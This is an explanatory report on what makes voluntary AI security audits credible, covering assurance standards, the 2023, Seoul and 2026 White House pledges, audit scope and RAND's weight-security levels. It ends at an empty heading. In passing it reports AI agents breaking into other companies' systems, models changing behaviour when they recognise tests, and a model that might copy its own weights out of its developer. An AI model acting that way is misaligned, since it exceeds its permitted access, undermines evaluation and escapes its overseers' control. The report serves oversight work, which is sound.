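# What makes a voluntary AI security audit credible

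## What an audit is, and how it differs from a pledge

An AI security audit is an examination in which an outside firm or institute compares evidence from inside an AI company with written requirements and reaches a reasoned conclusion about the company's security. It is voluntary when no law requires it. Accountants have long examined company accounts this way, but the practice is new for AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the outside checks in use at the end of 2025 and concluded that auditing in their sense of the word did not yet exist. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on promises. One is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, in which they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

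### What AI security covers

Security at an AI company starts with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The thief may be an outsider who breaks in over the network, or an employee or contractor who already has access. Someone could also alter the weights without stealing them, or sabotage the system that runs them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

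Two more dangers come from the model itself. A model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision may enter systems it has no reason to enter. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the accord's signatories have agreed to announce controls against models that access systems "in unexpected ways". People may also use a model to hack others.

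Brundage and colleagues class theft and sabotage as information security, a model that strays as unintended behaviour, and hacking with a model's help as misuse. These dangers require different checks. An auditor checks for theft by looking at access rights, logs, buildings and staff, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it will help a hacker. Even a thorough audit of information security alone could leave a reader with no idea how the model behaves once it is running.

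### The parties and the parts

The most complete rules for this kind of work come from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for auditors worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of almost anything other than past financial results. It requires at least three parties: the auditee, which is the company being examined; the auditor, who examines it; and the intended users, who rely on the report when deciding whether to buy, insure, regulate or trust.

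The auditor cannot be the auditee, the client or a user of the report. The auditee can be the client, so a company can hire its own auditor and still satisfy the three-party rule. The company can also be a user of the report, but not the only one. *The five elements*, a guide from the English accountants' institute, ICAEW, also stresses this condition. A review that only the company's managers read may well improve security, but it gives outsiders nothing to rely on. When an auditor does such a review by the same methods as an audit, IAASB requires the report to include a statement restricting its use to the company.

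An audit also needs criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Criteria are the written requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence. The IAASB asks that they be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results with them. A vague expectation such as "industry-leading protection" is not reliable enough to qualify, since two competent auditors could look at the same locks and logs and disagree about whether they lead the industry. Users must also be able to find out what the criteria were.

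Audit evidence must be sufficient in both quantity and quality. It may include records, interviews and tests that the auditor runs. The conclusion is the auditor's own written judgment of how the evidence measures up to the criteria. An audit differs in this respect from what accountants call an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, which can look very similar and which a company could truthfully call an outside review. In that kind of engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a set of checks, and the practitioner reports the results without drawing any conclusion from them.

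Often the company being audited first writes its own statement ("our controls met these requirements") and the auditor then tests it. The risk is that the statement leaves something out, so the IAASB counts an omission as a misstatement.

### Pledge, self-assessment, evaluation, audit, certification

Companies also offer the public several things that resemble audits, and the terms for them overlap in ordinary use. The most useful way to distinguish them is by what an outsider can justifiably conclude from each.

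| Term | What it is | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public promise of future conduct, with no outside check built in | The company has said what it intends to do |
| Self-assessment | A company's own report on whether it does what it says | The company will put its name to this account of itself |
| Evaluation | A test that measures what a model or system does, without necessarily judging the company against a standard | The model behaved this way under these test conditions |
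| Audit | A systematic outside examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion | The company met or missed these criteria, as far as the auditor's access and effort could establish |
| Certification | A pass mark, usually valid for a fixed time, for whoever meets a standard | An outside body decided that the company met this standard |

A promise to hire an auditor belongs in the first row, and stays there until the auditor reports.

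Self-assessments can be accurate, but a reader cannot tell which ones are, even though the people who write them know far more about the company than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressures on these employees: the company is also trying to ship products quickly, safety staff may feel pushed to narrow their questions or sign off early, and close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

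Evaluations measure how a model behaves in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make the results meaningful outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models. An auditor can use them as evidence about misuse or about models acting in unintended ways, but they don't show who has access to the model's weights.

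*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses "audit" for a company's internal reviews (first party), a customer's review of its supplier (second party), and an examination by an independent body (third party). A company that reports having "completed an audit" may therefore mean that its own staff did the work. The table uses the word more narrowly, to mean only an outside examination.

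Certification is usually defined as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, takes this definition from ISO's vocabulary for conformity assessment. An attestation is a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met, and when a company makes one about itself, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation* repeats the vocabulary's warning that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. The familiar example in security is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, which IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists among the main certification programmes. A certificate normally rests on an audit but leaves out most of what the auditor learned, so readers can see that the company passed but not whether it passed easily or barely.

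### Why companies ask for audits that no law demands

The law still does little to compel audits. An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in the United States to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), but the requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028. Until then, the reasons for an audit are mostly commercial, because the people who have to trust an AI company cannot see inside it.

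Brundage and colleagues describe who could use an audit. Without a shared outside audit, business customers and government purchasers would each have to investigate a supplier themselves, which few have the expertise to do. Insurers find AI risks new and hard to price, so some exclude them from coverage. Audits could give insurers a basis for setting premiums. An audit may also help a company or its customer show in court that they took reasonable care.

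The underlying problem is what economists call adverse selection. Good security is expensive but claiming to have it is free, so a careless company can make the same claim as a careful one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company has spent $50 million on guarding its weights and another $5 million, and that both publish the same sentence about taking security seriously. Buyers have no reason to pay the first company more, so its extra $45 million earns it nothing. Now suppose that an audit costs $2 million and that passing it brings in $20 million of extra sales. The careful company pays the fee and passes, but the careless one doesn't apply because it would have to spend another $45 million to pass.

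The example works only if the careless company would fail the audit. If the audit is so lax that both companies can pass for $2 million, the buyer can no longer use a pass to tell them apart. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by the head of a firm that sells such assessments, raises roughly this worry. The accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The point holds even though Desai has an interest in stricter rules for the trade.

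A buyer also can't infer much from a company's failure to get an audit, since the company may be careless or just small. Desai acknowledges that the cost of audits could put some developers at a disadvantage, as do Brundage and colleagues.

### Turning a promise into a claim that could be false

An audit can fail a company only on a claim that evidence could contradict. "We protect our model weights" is too vague for that, because any company with a password on its servers protects its weights in some sense. Even if someone stole the weights, the company could still say it had been protecting them.

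The first thing to add is the asset, meaning which weights and which copies of them, because a company may keep the same model in main storage, in backups, on researchers' machines and with a cloud provider. The second is the attacker, because a control that stops a curious contractor may be useless against a foreign intelligence service. The Illinois wording partly covers both. It specifies unreleased weights and both insiders and outsiders, but sets no level of skill for either group and leaves the developer to describe its own practices.

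The claim then needs a control, meaning the particular measure that should stop this attacker, along with a period and the evidence that would bear it out. With all five in place it might run as follows:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, no employee or contractor acting alone could move a complete copy of model M's weights out of the company's storage systems, because every transfer needed approval from two people outside the requester's team. The transfer logs, approval records and list of access rights for those six months support this.

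An auditor could find this claim false in several ways. The log might contain a transfer with only one approval. An administrator's account might be able to bypass the rule, which would make the claim false even if nobody had ever done so. A copy of the weights might turn up on a research machine that the rule does not cover. Missing logs for three weeks in April would not show the claim to be false, but they would prevent the auditor from fully supporting it. The IAASB requires an auditor in that position to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

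The rewritten claim is also much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover two insiders working together, an outsider who has taken over both approvers' accounts, or anyone who alters the weights without moving them. A company that wants credit for stopping these attacks has to make further claims and let the auditor test them too.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors could examine that claim and both find nothing wrong, even if one did much more work than the other. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, and readers can tell which one they have been given from the wording of the conclusion.

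For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the security team, read the approval policy, compare the monthly totals of transfers and approvals, and look at a few cases. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might draw a larger sample from the full log, match each transfer with its approvals, check the log against network records in case it is incomplete, and attempt a transfer with a single approval. The auditor then states the conclusion in positive form, as in IAASB's model wording, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law".

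Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much risk remains that the auditor approves a materially wrong claim. IAASB breaks this risk into the chance that the claim would be wrong if the company had no controls over it, the chance that the company's controls miss the error, and the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor directly influences only the last, by testing more or testing better. Reasonable assurance reduces the overall risk to an acceptably low level, but never to zero, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance leaves more risk and ranges from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. A limited assurance report must therefore summarise the work behind it and state that the assurance is substantially lower.

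The standard also bars an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance from switching to limited assurance for that reason. IAASB's principle is that users need more assurance where a wrong conclusion would hurt them more. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the case for reasonable assurance on claims about theft looks strong. Even reasonable assurance may not rule out deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues reserve that task for the highest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels.

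### Scope, dates, findings and reviewers

How much a sceptical outsider can learn from an audit depends partly on its scope and dates. The scope is the set of systems, places, people, threats and criteria that the audit covers, and those it leaves out. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The dates matter because an audit tests a past stretch of time, called the observation period, while its readers want to know about the present. Brundage and colleagues think that changes to an AI system can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

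Findings are specific statements, backed by evidence, that the company did or did not meet a requirement. If a company publishes only the favourable findings, or only the fact that an audit took place, readers have to take the rest on trust, much as they would a pledge. Readers also need to know who chose and paid the reviewers, what the reviewers were competent to judge, and whether they had helped design the controls they examined.

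## What AI companies pledged on security and what could be checked

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which dealt directly with the theft of model weights. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### The 2023 commitment on model weights

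The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, and run an insider threat programme to detect employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights.

An auditor could check some of this. The asset and one kind of attacker are clear, and an auditor could use access lists and logs to check whether access was limited. But the companies did not set a period for the promise or say what evidence would show that they had kept it. The standard was also loose, because the insider programme was supposed to match the protection that each company already gave its most valuable trade secrets. A company that guarded its trade secrets badly could therefore guard its weights just as badly and still keep its promise.

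The commitments also covered only some models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not cover companies that trained only weaker models. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

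The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described these pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies meant to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, but there was no arrangement for monitoring compliance in the meantime.

### What outsiders could find by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues used public documents to check whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Blog posts, technical reports and product policies counted, but leaks and press reports did not. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled the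 disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6 percent. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Accountants would be unlikely to consider such criteria reliable, since two people with the same rubric and the same kind of evidence differed on almost a quarter of the answers.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), and Apple came last with 13.3. The average probably overstates how well the companies did by a little. They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, where 14 of them got full scores, but many of those 14 made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

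Security of model weights had the lowest score of any commitment, at 17 percent. Each company could earn one point for having cybersecurity practices for its weights, one for having a programme to detect insider threats, and one for restricting access to the staff who needed it. With 16 companies, that makes 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google must have earned one each, for a total of eight. The other 11 companies scored zero. One sentence in the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores don't add up to that. Only Anthropic reported having an insider risk programme.

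A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. A company with an excellent insider-threat programme that it never mentions would score zero, just like a company with no programme at all. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, which was about capabilities and safety, so silence about the security of model weights did not break the pledge. They also had a respectable reason for silence, since detailed descriptions of security measures can help attackers. Weight security hardly applied to a few companies, because they developed few models of their own.

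The positive scores also need careful reading, because a company earned a point by publishing a document that described the practice, and nobody outside the company checked whether the practice existed. The points therefore rest on what this report calls self-assessments. The study is strong evidence of what companies disclosed but weak evidence of how good their security was.

The need for secrecy only partly explains why companies did not disclose more, however. At least one company met each of the three indicators, and a thief would probably gain little from learning that an insider-threat programme exists. Wang and colleagues conclude that the other companies could have disclosed more without endangering their security. They recommend that companies specify in future commitments what evidence would count as fulfilment, and report on each commitment, for example six months after making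 it.

### The Seoul commitments

The next pledges came in May 2024, when companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they agreed to assess the risks of their models before and during training and at deployment, and to stop work on a model they could not build or deploy safely. They also repeated, in almost the same words, the 2023 promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights.

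The new pledge was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state which risks the company would not tolerate and how it would manage them. Anyone could check whether a company had published one on time. A later auditor could also use the framework as criteria, although the company wrote it for itself.

Outside checking remained optional. The signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing whether they followed their frameworks, so a company could keep the promise by saying that no outsider took part.

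### The White House accord, clause by clause

The accord of 29 September 2026 was the first of these pledges to give outside auditors a regular role. President Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is titled *The White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is only the president's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore includes Meta and Nvidia, which both scored zero on weight security in the Wang study, but not Microsoft, which was one of the three best scorers.

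The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes them almost in full.

**Internal controls.** Each company is to monitor what its models can do, and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It is also to ensure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. This second requirement reflects recent cases, which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, of their AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

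"Cybersecurity" appears here beside biological and chemical threats, as a field in which a model might be dangerous, rather than as a promise to protect the company's own systems. None of the four layers mentions model weights, theft or insiders. The phrase "areas like" allows a company to include them, but an auditor could do everything described in the accord without finding out who can copy the weights. The 2023 commitment was more demanding on that subject.

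A single intrusion by a model would break this clause if it is read literally, because the company has promised to ensure that this doesn't happen. The company could reply that its controls were robust even though one attack got through, and the accord wouldn't settle the argument because it doesn't define "robust".

The companies promised that an "empowered" internal team would make sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. A company with no such team would plainly be in breach, but it is much harder to say when a team is too small, or has too little authority, to count as "empowered".

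**An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company is to work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". It may choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator may test how a model behaves without reaching a judgment on the company. OpenAI, for instance, has presented assessors embedded in the company as its way of fulfilling the accord. The company also decides what counts as "intended", because it designed the controls. If it means to review one percent of its agents' activity for signs of hacking and does so, the control is operating as intended, however many intrusions occur in the other 99 percent.

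The companies pledged that an independent committee of directors would receive reports from the internal team and the outside reviewers, and ensure that the company deals with what they find. Ignoring a serious finding would be a breach, but the reviewers and the directors themselves are best placed to notice it. The companies did not promise to show the reports to anyone else.

The companies may not be committed to even this much. The accord introduces its four layers as things that "we believe each company should implement". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because no evidence could show that a company had failed to believe something. Its writer used to negotiate agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment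 for security risks, which the law required to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The companies use "will" only when they say that they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

This reading is a little too harsh, since the closing lines state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An ordinary reader or a journalist would take that as a promise, but it has no legal force of its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that it sets out no consequences for a breach.

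### The dates set on 3 December

The accord had no deadlines. Officials from the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the companies at a meeting on 3 December 2026. (The White House listed SpaceX, but xAI signed the accord in September. Elon Musk leads both.) The table gives the dates in the White House statement, as CNA reported it, and what would break each promise.

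| Promise | Date | What would count as a breach | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce how and when the company will introduce its technical controls | 31 December 2026 | No announcement | Yes |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | No team | Only if the company describes it |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | No auditor hired | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
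| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | No standards in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No attempt to hold the meeting | Hardly |
| Finish the first audit | None | Nothing | – |
| Publish the auditor's findings | Never promised | Nothing | – |

The dates are an improvement because a company can now miss one. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. None has promised to name its auditor, but a refusal to answer would still be informative.

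The companies have set a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for anything the auditor produces. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signed a contract on 31 December 2026 for a report due in 2029 would meet the hiring deadline. A company would also meet it if its auditor reported in March, found serious failures, and sent the report to a board committee that kept it private.

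The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, though an auditor needs criteria before judging anything. The auditor could sensibly help find gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them will later be examining some of their own work. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so unless an auditor works remarkably fast, the directors will hold that first review without an audit report.

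The White House statement also describes the job differently. In the accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, which means examining its systems and records. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing observation of the models. A contract could require either or both, and the buyer of an AI service would need to see it to know which.

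### The case for the accord

According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised that preference on the day of the signing. Trump said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported, and that the United States should not "stifle" the technology with restrictions. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, called it a significant positive step. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he argued that several layers of audit and review should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

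A better argument than confidence is that companies acting voluntarily can try different approaches and design them for purposes other than keeping legal risk low, a point made by Wang and colleagues, who are not strong supporters of voluntary pledges. This flexibility matters because AI auditing is a young field, and a law passed now might lock in a poor method for years. The accord also takes effect quickly. Companies have to hire their auditors within about three months of signing, a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

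The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could write shared criteria, though its members would be the companies bound by them. But when the task force started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

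The industry can learn from a company's experiments only if outsiders can see the results. The 2023 commitments gave companies the same freedom, and by the end of 2024 most had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. Some signatories had already asked for more than a pledge. In mid-September, two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for regulation requiring transparency and third-party audits of all frontier AI companies in the United States. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 policy paper from OpenAI, argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". These earlier statements make it hard for either company to present the accord as sufficient, though neither was wrong to sign it.

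### Who counts as an auditor

Avani Desai of the assessment firm Schellman welcomes the accord, though it does not specify who may carry out the assessments or what independence means. It also has no rules for handling assessors' conflicts of interest, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing.

Desai thinks the gap will matter most when an assessor finds something unwelcome. Suppose an assessor discovers a serious security flaw in a model, and the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. If the assessor gives way, the internal team and the board committee receive a softened account. They may then follow the accord's procedure perfectly and still fix the wrong thing. On this view, the fourth layer depends on the third, since the directors can act only on what the assessor was willing to write down.

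The objection also concerns competence. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence for them. According to Desai, neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system, so a company could hire an honest auditor who is unable to do half the work. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, formal accreditation.

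Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, which raises the question of whether each remedy would improve audits or mainly restrict who may sell them. Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and helps every reader. Accreditation is harder to judge because it could exclude small technical groups that test models well but have never been through an accountant's quality review.

### What the law adds

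The accord has no legal force, but a company that makes false statements about its security can still break the law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

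In 2020, the FTC alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which only the participants in a call can unlock, while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. The FTC could challenge the claim because it was specific enough to be false. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but the settlement legally required it to run a security programme and have an independent assessor review the programme every two years.

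The wording of a company's security claims can affect whether a lawsuit over them goes forward, as the case against the software company SolarWinds shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in 2023 after hackers used its software to break into its customers' networks. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including claims based on general assurances in press releases and blog posts, which the judge considered too vague for investors to rely on. The judge let the SEC proceed with its claims over a security statement on the company's website, which made specific claims about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

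On its own, the law on deception gives companies a reason to make vague security statements, which are the least useful to an auditor. "We take security seriously" is almost impossible to sue over, while a regulator can test the statement that "two people must approve every transfer of weights". The accord's main promises are also hard to call false, because they express beliefs about what companies should do. But a company that reports it has kept the promise is making a statement of fact, such as "We have hired an independent auditor" or "our auditor found that our controls work". The second could mislead if the company left out the auditor's main criticisms.

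California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, much like those promised in Seoul, and must not misstate whether they follow it. The framework has to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders. A large developer that describes an insider-threat programme it doesn't have therefore risks a penalty.

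The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. SB 53 also doesn't cover every statement about the accord. It covers a claim about an auditor only if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or the company's own framework.

The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that has never let anyone test its controls may be able to say honestly that it believed they worked. That would be much harder to say if an auditor had told it they didn't.

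## Scope: what the audit examines and what it leaves out

An auditor can report failing controls only if they are within the audit's scope. Under the White House accord, each company sets that scope in its contract with the outside auditor it hires.

### How a company and its auditor set the scope

The audit starts with a list of assets, which for model weights means every copy of every version. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes five settings in which a company may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and a customer's own machines. Any asset missing from the list will be missing from the audit, so the auditor should compare the list with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as storage bills.

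The company and the auditor decide which buildings, networks, subsidiaries and suppliers the audit will cover. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes how Google's privacy assessor left out Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it. A new subsidiary may need time to adopt its owner's controls, but if the two networks connect before then, an attacker may get in through the subsidiary.

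The scope also specifies which attackers the audit considers, because that choice determines which tests make sense. Checking a sample of access approvals is a reasonable test of defenses against a contractor, but to test defenses against an intelligence service, the auditor would need testers who have dealt with such agencies before.

They also choose the criteria and agree on which systems the auditor may use, which records it may read and which employees it may interview. Poor access can undermine an audit even if its written scope is good. Reviewers hired by Uber reported that its data security programme was reasonably designed, but they had only read policies and talked to employees. A security expert quoted by Gray compares a reviewer who checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords with one who tries to set up access with a weak password.

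Lastly, the auditor records what the audit leaves out. Uber's reviewers stated that a technical audit of its security controls was outside their scope, so readers could tell that the review had not tested them. A narrow scope can break the law when a regulator has ordered the assessment. In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, a college-savings service, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". No regulator checks the scope of a voluntary audit, so readers have to check it themselves.

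The scope may also need to change during the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust it as problems emerge. For example, if the auditor of model M finds a copy of the weights on a partner's server, the contract should let them examine it, or at least report that they could not.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 would tell a reader

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Only security is compulsory (Falk, 2023, *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained*). The supplier's management chooses both the categories and the services that the report covers, according to a 2011 passage from the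 institute's journal quoted by the compliance firm Agency.

For an AI company, the choice of which services to audit probably matters more. The company could get a clean SOC 2 report on the business version of its chatbot while the machines that hold its unreleased weights stay out of scope. That report would still be useful to customers who want to know whether strangers can read their data. The accountant who issues it has examined controls over access, system changes and suppliers, either on a single date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2). But the SOC 2 criteria don't specify how strong an attacker the controls should stop, and they don't require anyone to test whether the model would help a hacker.

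Under ISO 27001, the company decides which parts of its organisation to include, assesses the risks there and selects controls to reduce them. It must then write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and gives its reasons. The statement must also justify leaving out any of the controls in the standard's annex (93 in the 2022 edition).

A sceptical reader can learn more from this statement than from the certificate, because the statement lists the exclusions. A company that leaves out the control on outsourced software development, for instance, has to explain why. But the company doesn't have to publish the statement, and a reader who sees only the certificate won't know what was excluded.

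The main weakness of this kind of certification is that management decides how much risk to accept, so two AI companies could hold the same certificate even if only one of them had prepared for an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Another expert quoted by Gray compares it to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier only confirms that the company cleared it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a certifier can object to an exclusion that contradicts the company's own risk assessment.

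### RAND's five security levels

RAND instead defined five security levels, one for each of five classes of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them employees of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a particular attack is generally introduced at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below.

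| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy even for authorised staff, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
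| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A reader would learn much more about a company's protection against theft from an audit confirming that it met SL3 than from a SOC 2 report, because the level specifies the kind of thief the company must be able to stop. Neighbouring levels can differ greatly. RAND left insiders out of SL2, while warning that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company at SL2 could be an easy target for its own staff. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

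RAND did not write the levels for auditors, and cautioned that they were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Two competent auditors might disagree just as widely about whether a company had reached SL4. They would disagree less if they reported on each measure separately instead of awarding a level.

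The levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out the protection of source code and training data, as well as sabotage and misuse of the public service. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), fills some of these gaps by applying the same approach to the know-how that makes models better. It identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how and proposes five separate levels of protection. An employee can give away a valuable method in a short conversation, so a company that guards its weights perfectly may still lose the knowledge a rival needs to build its own model.

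The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has turned RAND's top security level into draft requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers sabotage as well as theft, and adds research, software and the data going into and out of models to the list of assets. The attackers it considers have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

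The draft is not yet a full set of criteria for an auditor, because it leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs. It has no measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, although Thiergart and colleagues regard such a model as a kind of insider. It also allows a company's own security chief to accredit its secure facilities, so an outside auditor would need to check those facilities again.

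### Closing one route out of four

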